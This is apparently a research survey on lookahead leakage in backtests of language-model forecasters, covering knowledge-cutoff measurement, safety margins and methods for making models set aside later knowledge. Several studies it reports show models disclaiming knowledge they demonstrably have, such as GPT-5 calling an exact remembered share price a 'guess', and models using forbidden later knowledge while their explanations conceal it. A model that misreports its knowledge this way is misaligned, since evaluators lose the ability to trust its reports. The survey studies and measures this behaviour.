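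Evaluators who write their own questions can replace easy ones. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, built a system that generates questions about coming events and learns to make them harder. For a women's weightlifting final with a clear favourite, it replaced a question about who would win gold with one about the winner's total in kilograms. On the harder set of questions, the forecasting system's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.53. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before, which suggests that the new questions were not simply unpredictable.

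### Purging and embargo

Overlapping periods leak information about test answers when developers train or adjust a forecasting system on some settled questions and test it on others. For example, the average temperature for 1 to 30 June and the average for 6 June to 5 July share 25 days, so a system that has learned one average has most of the information that determines the other.

Marcos López de Prado, a researcher in quantitative finance, describes a remedy in the book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018). Applied to forecasting questions, it works as follows:

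1. Give every question a period, which runs from its as-of date to its first public report. If the outcome is measured over a period that began earlier, start there instead.
2. Choose a block of time and use the questions in it for testing.
3. Purge the training set by removing every question whose period overlaps with that of a test question.
4. Add an embargo by also removing training questions that begin shortly after the test block, because conditions carry over from one week to the next.

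Suppose the test questions span all of June and the embargo lasts 14 days. The middle column shows how the method treats four possible training questions, and the last column shows what a backtest of a language model needs.

| Period of the training question | Purging and embargo | Backtest of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 20 May | Keep | Keep |
| 15 May to 10 June | Remove (overlap) | Remove |
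| 5 July to 31 July | Remove (embargo) | Remove |
| 20 July to 20 August | Keep | Remove |

The difference in the last row arises because López de Prado designed the method for cross-validation, in which each block of data is used in turn as the test set and the model trains on the rest, both earlier and later. That can work for a statistical model that learns only general relations between numbers, but a language model also learns facts. A question written in late July may mention who won an election in June, and no embargo of reasonable length prevents this.

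In a backtest, every training question must therefore have had a public answer before the earliest as-of date in the test block. The evaluator uses nothing from after the block, so an embargo there is unnecessary. A gap before the block is still useful, because a training question settled on 31 May may reveal a good deal about one that opens on 1 June.

### A benchmark built like an event study

CruxBench, by Dai and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It is designed to test whether a model can identify in advance the development, or "crux", that would most change the odds on a larger question, rather than to test forecasts. Given a Polymarket question and up to ten earlier news articles, the model proposes a yes-or-no question that should be settled within a given period, usually 30 days. The benchmark then measures how far the market moved when the proposed question was settled.

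The measurement is a small event study. AI agents date the moment at which enough evidence was public. The researchers take the average market price over the 24 hours before it, *p*, and over the 24 hours after it, *p′*. The score is the information gained, in bits:

score = *p′* log₂(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *p′*) log₂((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*))

The measure is zero if the price does not change and grows with the size of the move in either direction. The periods end at least three days before the larger question resolves, to exclude the market's final move towards 0 or 1.

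The choice of date can greatly change a score. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in a prediction market bet on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. When the French authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. Models that had asked about an arrest scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 had asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had already adjusted to the arrests, and the model scored 0.002 bits. A forecasting question about the charges would have had the same weakness, because much of the uncertainty was gone by 26 October.

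The researchers also varied the averaging period from 1 to 48 hours. The models' ranking stayed much the same except with the shortest periods, probably because random price movements interfere.

Those tests do not show that 24 hours is long enough to catch early news. If the news started to leak two days ahead, the "before" price already reflects part of it, and the score comes out too low. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this. In the merger data, comparing the day before with the day after would have missed most of the early rise.

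The three-day buffer has a similar limit. If it counts back from Polymarket's formal resolution, a long dispute can span all three days, so that the answer is public throughout the buffer. Counting back from the first public report would fix this, but it would require dating the larger questions as carefully as the cruxes.

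## When does a model's knowledge end?

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models. Paleka and colleagues point out that this cutoff is meant to tell users when answers may start to be out of date. It does not guarantee that the training data contain nothing newer, although evaluators often treat it as the end of the model's knowledge.

Companies also mean different things by the date. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists two cutoffs. One marks the end of the training data. The other, for "reliable knowledge", marks the point up to which the model knows the most and is least likely to be wrong. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they differ for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Its reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that it was trained on data up to July 2025. An evaluator who uses the February date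 might test the model on events from April 2025, which its training data cover.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an exact day, 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives only a month, June 2026, for all four models in its newest line-up. The rule for dates without times applies here too, so "June 2026" has to count as the last moment of 30 June.

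Even an accurate cutoff date may apply only to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train the model further on newer material, such as users' preferences between answers, which can add a small amount of information from after the cutoff.

Pretraining itself can have stages with different dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo2-7B, an open model with two pretraining stages. The researchers had it continue phrases like "In 2021 there" and looked for the first year in which a present or future verb ("is", "will") was more likely than a past one ("was"). That year was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second.

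Information can also reach a model after training. Companies put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) warns that several services switch on search or other tools by default, so evaluators must turn them off to test the model alone. A company may also change a model without changing its name. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) left one model out of their tests in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* because they could not verify which version the service was running.

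### The release date

The release date is a firm limit on a model's knowledge only if nobody changes the model's weights (its parameters) afterwards. Evaluators can ensure this for an open-weight model by keeping a downloaded copy. If a model runs only on a company's servers, they depend on the company to keep the version fixed, which most companies do, according to Paleka and colleagues.

The number of questions this limit excludes varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, so relying on the release date discards more than four months of questions. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, the loss is about two months. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024, it is more than a year.

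### Measuring the boundary with old documents

Evaluators who need those months, or who have no stated cutoff date, can try to measure when the model's knowledge ends. An early method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text word by word. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

For *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's average perplexity on each month's versions, leaving out the most extreme values. They called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

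The method gave a knowledge cutoff of March 2020 for three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from that month. For RedPajama, whose training data included a 2023 copy, it gave mid-2019. The researchers searched the training data for the cause and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. These older versions had come in through general collections of web pages, and the software for removing duplicates had missed them.

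So the method finds the version of Wikipedia that dominates the training data, which may be years older than the newest version there. The RedPajama model, for example, had also trained on the 2023 articles, so the method is a poor guard against leakage. Van Adrichem and colleagues later tested the method on 13 models with known cutoffs. Its estimates were too early for all of them, by 2.71 years on average. Their own verb test missed by 0.85 years, which is still far too coarse for a backtest. A version of the test that included months put OLMo2-7B's cutoff in January 2029, five years too late.

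### Measuring it with news questions

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models directly on news from 2021 to 2025 with 1,713 questions, about seven for each week of news. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel early on 4 December 2024. The researchers chose the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates and rejected those that a model could answer without the news, such as questions about the date of a holiday. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer.

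An algorithm then searched for changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. It does not need to know in advance how many there are, and in many models it found more than one. These are its results for Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025:

| Period of the news | Average score (0 to 2) | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 29% |
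| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 47% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023, with more limited additions after that. But at least 11 of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a changepoint between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same week. The questions may instead get harder around that date, or the developers may all draw on the same public text collections.

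A model's score can also fall because it was trained not to answer. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff, regardless of what the training data contain, and the benchmark's instructions invite the answer "I don't know". For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the algorithm put the only changepoint at 29 October 2023, after which the model declined 99% of the questions.

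This is the version that gave Paleka and colleagues the date of the Biden–Xi meeting after they told it that its cutoff was a month later. They caution that it may have guessed the day, but a denial the model drops so easily is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Asking the model for its cutoff works no better. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before OpenAI's date and two years before the changepoint in its scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked OLMo2 models for the current year. Before fine-tuning (later training on example conversations), the answers varied with the wording of the question. After fine-tuning, every wording produced 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. A model's answer about its cutoff may therefore reflect those conversations more than the text it was first trained on.

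### Measuring it on the task itself

Jia argues that an evaluator should measure a model's knowledge boundary on the same kind of task as the backtest. In HindsightBench, a model receives only a date and must recall which way the market then went. Jia repeats this 20 times for each month. The model's boundary is the last month in which its recall rate exceeds 10%. Three small models recalled the right direction no more often than chance, so Jia assigned them no boundary.

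The boundaries of the other 12 models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models have official cutoffs. Five of their boundaries fell three to eight months before the official cutoff, and one matched it. GPT-5.4-mini's boundary fell one month after its official cutoff, which is within the method's error.

Because the models' boundaries are so far apart, evaluators cannot use one "post-cutoff" period for all of them. Jia also showed models economic data with the dates removed and asked them to name the month. The test used a fixed 17-month period that was supposed to fall after the cutoffs, but nine of those months were inside one model's own measured boundary. That model gave usable answers for 16 of the 17 months and identified 11 correctly, including only three of the eight months beyond its boundary.

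The result also depends on the settings. Moving the 10% threshold to values between 5% and 20% changed nine of the 12 boundaries by at most a month, but moved one by nine months. Making the models' answers less random shifted another boundary by four months.

### Measuring it with economic facts

FinDendro, the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem of declined answers. It contains 2,226 dated American facts from January 1999 to September 2026: monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. One question asks for headline inflation in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The right answer is the figure first published, even if it was later revised.

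A model could do well on such questions without remembering anything, because economic figures change slowly. For 47% of the numerical facts, picking the option closest to the previous month's value gives the right answer, so the researchers exclude these facts when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of the months, so for rate questions the researchers average the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months. Always answering "unchanged" then scores only a third. This leaves 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 0.27.

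They then place the boundary with a midpoint rule. If *B* is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and *C* is the score from guessing, the threshold is

*T* = *C* + ½(*B* − *C*)

The boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold *T*. For a model that scored 0.87 on the earlier years, *T* would be 0.57.

A separate question about each fact lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing. The responses show up to what date the model chooses answers that claim knowledge. The table compares both boundaries with the stated cutoff and with the date each model gives when asked.

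| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's dates agree almost perfectly, but it understates its knowledge of individual facts. It answered 76% of the controlled questions correctly but chose "I know" for only 38% of all facts. The gap was largest for share prices, where it answered 59% correctly and claimed to know 5%. Llama-3.3-70B overstated its knowledge, answering 43% correctly and claiming to know 48%.

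Keeping only the facts that GPT-5 disclaims does little to remove leakage from a backtest. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the controlled facts from before its boundary, yet still answered 75% of those correctly. For instance, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave a "guess" of $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

Qian and colleagues also tested the common instruction to answer as if it were an earlier date. Each prompt began by telling the model to assume that today was the last day of the preceding month. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to 0%, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. The next section covers other attempts to make models set knowledge aside.

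When GPT-5 was told that it was 31 December 2020, it again chose $55.51 for Intel, this time as a prediction. In a backtest, that would count as a remarkable forecast. Before its boundary, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions and got 82% of those right. After the boundary, its accuracy was 39%.

### Why knowledge fades early but still leaks

In most of these measurements, a model's knowledge ends before its stated cutoff, so the stated date looks conservative, and Qian and colleagues say it generally is. The worry, however, is that models may know about events after the stated cutoff.

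A model's measured knowledge boundary is the point where its average accuracy drops, but leakage depends on individual facts. One well-remembered article is enough to leak the answer to a question, even if the model has forgotten or never learned most of what happened that month.

Average accuracy probably drops before the training data ends because people keep writing about events for years. A model with training data up to December 2023 has almost three years of articles about January 2021, but only a few weeks of articles about early December 2023. Of the events in those last weeks, the model is most likely to learn about the major ones, because people quickly write a lot about them. Forecasting questions also tend to be about major events.

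A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different kinds of fact. According to FinDendro, Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of prices and economic statistics has ended by mid-2021. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the same model averages 1.41 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, and its score does not fall to its lowest level until September. An evaluator who relied on the financial cutoff and asked the model to forecast the news of 2022 would be testing its memory.

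For Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the dates span nine months. Jia's boundary is four months before the reliable cutoff of February 2025, so it falls in October 2024, and the model's training data run until July 2025.

### Can a measured boundary certify a clean period?

Leakage can still occur after a boundary set by the midpoint rule, because the rule puts the boundary where the model has lost about half of its usual advantage over guessing, and the other half may persist for a while. GPT-5 scored 0.33 on the 231 controlled facts after its boundary, compared with about 0.27 for guessing.

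How much remembered information could that be? Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest:

score = 0.27 + 0.73*k*

A score of 0.33 gives *k* = 0.06 / 0.73 ≈ 0.08, or about 19 of the 231 facts. If a forecasting system would otherwise answer 0.5 on every question, knowing 8% of the answers improves its average Brier score by 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. That is most of the gap between the general public and the top forecasters on ForecastBench.

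The true share could also be zero. With 231 questions, luck alone typically moves the score by about 0.03, so 0.33 is only just outside what guessing would produce. The 95% range for *k* runs from zero to about 0.16. These figures are rough because they treat the interest-rate questions like all the others. Some of the excess may also be skill, since a model can sometimes extrapolate a trend, and the researchers' control removes only the simplest way of doing so.

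Even if GPT-5 had scored exactly 0.27, the same calculation would still give an upper limit of 8% for the share of facts it knew. Lowering that limit to 1% would take around 14,000 questions from after the boundary, but the whole collection from which Qian and colleagues drew their sample has only 20,972 facts, spread over almost 28 years. A test that found no knowledge of later share prices also would not show that the model knows as little about later elections.

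A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. When Qian and colleagues tried thresholds closer to the guessing score, the boundaries became unstable because random variation could push the accuracy above or below the threshold. They warn against using the benchmark to certify that a period is free of leaks.

A measured boundary can still show that a model's stated cutoff is too early. If the model reliably recalls facts from after that cutoff, the evaluator should use a later date. The evaluator should keep the stated date even if the model fails to recall facts from before it.

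### Choosing a safety margin

The safety margin follows from the possible errors in two dates. Let *K* be the assumed end of the model's knowledge and *F* the recorded time of the first public report. The model's knowledge may run up to *a* days past *K*, and the answer may have come out up to *b* days before *F*. The evaluator needs even the latest possible knowledge to end before the earliest possible report:

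*K* + *a* < *F* − *b*

which means that

*F* − *K* > *a* + *b*

The safety margin is therefore *a* + *b*. The errors add up because both can go the wrong way on the same question.

Dating the answer determines *b*, which may be a few hours for a well-documented announcement, or days when the record could be missing earlier reports.

*a* depends on which date is used as *K*. If *K* is the release date of fixed weights, *a* is zero, provided that search is off and the system prompt contains no later news. If *K* is the training-data cutoff, Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months, but there is little evidence for an exact number. Jia's latest overshoot is one month. LLMLagBench found a changepoint for a version of GPT-3.5 in April 2022, seven months after its stated cutoff, which suggests that the model has some knowledge from the months in between. A "reliable knowledge" date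 is a poor choice for *K* if the developer also publishes a training-data cutoff.

The buffer never needs to extend past the release date. With a buffer of three months, the two Claude models come out like this:

| Model | Training cutoff, read as the end of the month | Cutoff plus three months | Release date | Assumed end of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
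| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

The three-month buffer lets a test use 40 more days of questions for Fable 5 than waiting for the release date would, but no more for Fable 5.1. It also carries the risk that three months is too short. Paleka and colleagues note that the buffer will more often add no questions as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs.

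The formula for the margin covers only the weak condition, that the model has not seen the answer. For the strong condition, its knowledge must also end by the as-of date. Adding the gap for early leaks gives two requirements:

*K* + *a* ≤ as-of date

as-of date + gap ≤ *F* − *b*

Suppose an evaluator tests Fable 5, uses its release date of 9 June as *K* and wants a gap of seven days. The earliest as-of date is 10 June, since the release day may be partly covered. The first recorded public report of a question's answer is from 20 June, but an earlier one could have appeared up to two days before, so the answer counts as public from 18 June. That is later than 17 June, the as-of date plus the gap, so the question passes. If the recorded report were from 18 June, the answer would count as public from 16 June, and the evaluator would have to drop the question.

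## Can a model be made to set aside what it knows?

Evaluators have few usable questions for the newest models, because little has happened since those models' training data ended. Comparing several models makes the shortage worse, since every question must come after the latest training cutoff. Evaluators would therefore like to use older questions and have the models forecast without using answers they may well have read.

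Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define what a model would have to do to set aside what it knows. Let *θ* be the model's parameters after training on all its data, and *θₜ* the parameters the same training would have produced using only text up to the as-of date *t*. *Q* is the question and *P* is any extra instruction.

Wanted: answer(*θₜ*, *Q*)

Observed: answer(*θ*, *Q*, *P*)

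An evaluator can try to bring the two together by adding an instruction, rewriting the question's text, or changing the model or its output.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, testing nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They classed 201 questions as resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 as resolved after it. They set the date in the instruction at 1 January 2023, before any of the questions had resolved.

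If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets. Without it, their Brier scores averaged about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones, a gap of 0.13. The instruction closed 48% of that gap, and the paper's headline figure of 52% is the share that remained.

The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for six ordinary models and 0.086 for three reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Even the smaller gap is more than twice the one between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench.

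A difference in difficulty between the old and new questions probably doesn't explain these numbers. Human forecasters on Metaculus, scored on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, averaged 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read so much about major political events.

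Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to detect leakage. An automated audit found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models', yet the reasoning models had the larger gap. In one of the clear violations, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a country would join NATO in 2023 and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, which they did that March. Other cases are harder to judge. A Gemini model cited a historical rate of 10–20% but gave a probability of 0.04 that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Li and colleagues suspect that the answer reflected knowledge of the outcome, but a forecaster in early 2023 could have given the same answer without that knowledge.

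An instruction works best when the question asks directly for the fact that the model should ignore. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave three models earlier cutoffs and counted how often their answers shifted towards those of the earlier date:

| What the model should ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
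| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| The effects of a later event | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. Forecasting questions are often like this, with many later events relevant to the answer.

Two reasoning models did much better on the third kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. These results need not conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models, because the two studies measure different things. A model can infer what people expected in 2018 while retaining information about what happened in 2021. A backtest requires the model's accuracy to fall to the level it would have without that information.

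Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no such fall when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010. Asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after. Beyond its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. (In FinDendro, too, Qian and colleagues found that declaring an earlier date left accuracy unchanged.)

They argue that a drop in accuracy would not have settled the question either. A model that remembers the outcome but imitates a worse forecaster can give the same answers as one that has set the memory aside.

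### The same figures under a false date

Two researchers at Russia's central bank devised a check that does not depend on how hard the questions are. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, proceed like this:

1. Give the model economic figures from a real date. For 15 May 2005, these are an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%.
2. Tell it to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 apart from these figures.
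3. Ask for a forecast one year ahead, and repeat the request 100 times.
4. Do the same again with identical figures and the same instruction, but say that today is 15 February 2030.
5. Compare the two sets of forecasts.

A model that followed the instruction would know nothing about conditions in either 2005 or 2030, so the date should make no difference. Eliseev and Seleznev tested three open-weight models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. The models forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. All three failed the test on all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

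The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. They put more weight on the risk of inflation when the date was given as 2030, and their forecasts were higher. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its 2008 forecasts without mentioning any real event, and its explanations looked sound until the researchers compared them with those for 2030.

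This failure shows that the models used knowledge from after the stated cutoff, but not necessarily that they used the outcome. A real forecaster in November 2008 also knew about the financial crisis, but the models had been told to ignore the preceding three years. In a second version of the test, the researchers moved the cutoff up to the forecast date. The models failed again, though here knowledge from before the cutoff can explain a difference, since any forecaster in May 2021 knew about the pandemic. Clear references to later events were rare in the explanations the researchers read, but one forecast dated August 2008 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

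A model might also react to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and the fake date, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. Passing the test would not prove that a model is free of leakage, because leakage could affect its forecasts in the same way under both versions of the prompt. The test also requires a question that makes sense in any year, which rules out most questions about particular elections or wars.

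### Hiding names and dates

Finance researchers anonymise texts by removing names, dates and other clues, so that a model cannot tell which company a text is about and recall what happened to it. Entity neutering automates this by having a language model repeatedly mask identifying terms and paraphrase the text until a separate model no longer recognises the company.

William Mullins, one of the method's developers, presented results for more than 500,000 financial news articles. Language models given the neutered articles named the right company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify the company, their judgements of whether the news was good or bad matched their judgements of the original text more than 90% of the time, and predicted share returns about as well.

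The survey *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) argues for anonymisation and for point-in-time models, which train only on text from before a fixed date. Developers of both methods helped write the survey. It argues that the harm from lookahead leakage varies by application and has to be measured, which requires a benchmark without leakage. Anonymised ("neutered") text could provide one for an existing model without retraining.

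Removing a company's name from a text often fails to hide which company it is. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) censored company names in extracts from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Language models recovered 70% of the names. When the researchers censored the dates, the years a model inferred had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones.

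Lopez-Lira and colleagues used entity neutering to mask names, places, numbers and dates in earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, including the quarter and year. The masked text mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centres and a large order that the customer had asked to delay. GPT-4o also identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

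Long calls contain more clues than news articles, which may explain why Mullins's results look so much better. Even so, this kind of check covers only the models and prompts the researchers tried. A model may also benefit without naming the company. If it recognises only that a text concerns an airline in early 2020, it can still draw on a good deal of training data about how the year went.

Masking is harder still for questions about world events. "Will country A and country B agree a ceasefire by date X?" omits the background a forecaster needs, and adding enough to make a forecast possible will usually identify the war.

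### Why a changed score need not measure leakage

Comparing a model's scores on original and anonymised text can give a misleading measure of leakage. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge news headlines and traded on its judgements. Within the period covered by the model's training data, the trading strategy performed better when company names were removed. If the difference measured leakage, this result would mean that leakage had made the strategy perform worse.

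Their explanation is a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of news about that company. Removing the company's name removed both the distraction and any leakage, and the distraction had the larger effect. Removing names also seemed to help with news from after the model's cutoff, when leakage was impossible, but that result was only borderline significant.

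Anonymising text can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to leakage. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that anonymised text lost much of its value for prediction. The study found little sign that the original text had an extra advantage before the model's cutoff, as it should have had if leakage were the cause. Anonymising had removed context that the model needed to understand the text. Numbers and the names of firms and executives carried more of the lost information than place names did.

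Three effects are therefore mixed together:

worsening of the score = leakage removed + context lost − distraction removed

Suppose masking worsens a model's average Brier score by 0.020 on questions from before its training cutoff, and by 0.015 on similar questions from after the cutoff, where there is no leakage through training. If masking otherwise affects the two sets in the same way, leakage accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.020.

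### Training only on old text

A point-in-time model avoids the problem by never learning about later events. One version of ChronoGPT, a family of such models by Songrun He and colleagues, was pretrained on text up to December 1999. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) compares it with two ordinary models by using each to turn news into numbers for a trading strategy. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, was 1.38 with ChronoGPT, 1.79 with RoBERTa and 3.62 with Llama-2. ChronoGPT may have done worse because it had no knowledge of later events or because it is a weaker model.

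Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, come closer to separating these explanations by comparing versions from the same family. For each year's headlines, they used the version trained up to the year before, and then repeated the test with the newest version, which had learned from later years too:

| Model | Sharpe ratio without later text | Sharpe ratio with later text |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
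| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Later text helped every model, by 4% for the first and 70% for the last. The largest gain is much smaller than the difference between ChronoGPT and Llama-2, so leakage may explain only part of that difference, though the studies used different strategies and data.

Point-in-time models are small because each as-of date requires its own training run, or at least its own saved version. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, compared with 235 billion for the Qwen3 model in the fake-date tests. They acknowledge that point-in-time models are still much weaker than the leading open ones, but they found that avoiding leakage reduced their trading portfolios' performance very little. That is encouraging for research on share prices. Forecasting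 whether a government will fall probably requires more general knowledge and reasoning, so it probably depends more on the model's size.

The larger difficulty for an evaluator is that a point-in-time model is a different model, so its score does not show how well Claude or GPT would have forecast with the same information. Finding that out would require their developers to retrain them for each as-of date. Evaluators can still use a point-in-time model to gauge how much memory contributes to a score.

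Sarkar and Vafa point out that information can also leak through the choice of old documents for training. A model trained on news about companies that later survived, for example, learns something about which companies would survive, even if every article is old.

### Filtering the answer claim by claim

Other methods keep the large model and intervene while it writes. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer the large model's choice of words with two small models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. FinCAD, from Li, Wang and Ma's *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), also suppresses memories while the model writes. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) explains that unlearning, which deletes information permanently, suits backtests poorly because each question may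 have a different as-of date.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead check the reasons that a model gives. Their system, TimeSPEC, works in five steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft.
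4. The supervisor checks the new claims.
5. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim moves the forecast, averaged over the different combinations in which the model might see the claims. If *φᵢ* is this influence and *ℓᵢ* is 1 for a claim from after the as-of date and 0 otherwise, then

leakage rate = Σ|*φᵢ*|*ℓᵢ* / Σ|*φᵢ*|

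With three claims of influence 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, of which only the second is too recent, the leakage rate is 30%.

The researchers used 2,769 questions. For 1,942 of them, the outcome came before every model's cutoff. The table compares TimeSPEC on these questions with date-filtered search alone, with accuracy converted to Brier scores:

| Model | Leakage rate, search alone | Leakage rate, TimeSPEC | Brier score, search alone | Brier score, TimeSPEC |
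|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Filtering cut the leakage rate by 83–89% and lowered accuracy, which the researchers define as one minus the Brier score, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The other 827 questions were controls that resolved after every cutoff, so only search could leak the answer. On these, TimeSPEC reduced the leakage rate from 17–19% to 3–4%.

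The small loss of accuracy could mean that the leaks had mattered little, or that the models were still using what they had memorised. TimeSPEC checks only written claims, and the same model makes the final forecast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it from the model. A model that has memorised an outcome could still favour it while citing only approved claims. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* similarly reports inflated scores alongside explanations that showed no leaked knowledge.

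A smaller test on share prices illustrates the difficulty. Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five American shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With only an instruction to ignore later events, the model scored 0.704. With TimeSPEC it scored 0.613, which Zhang and colleagues regard as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic.

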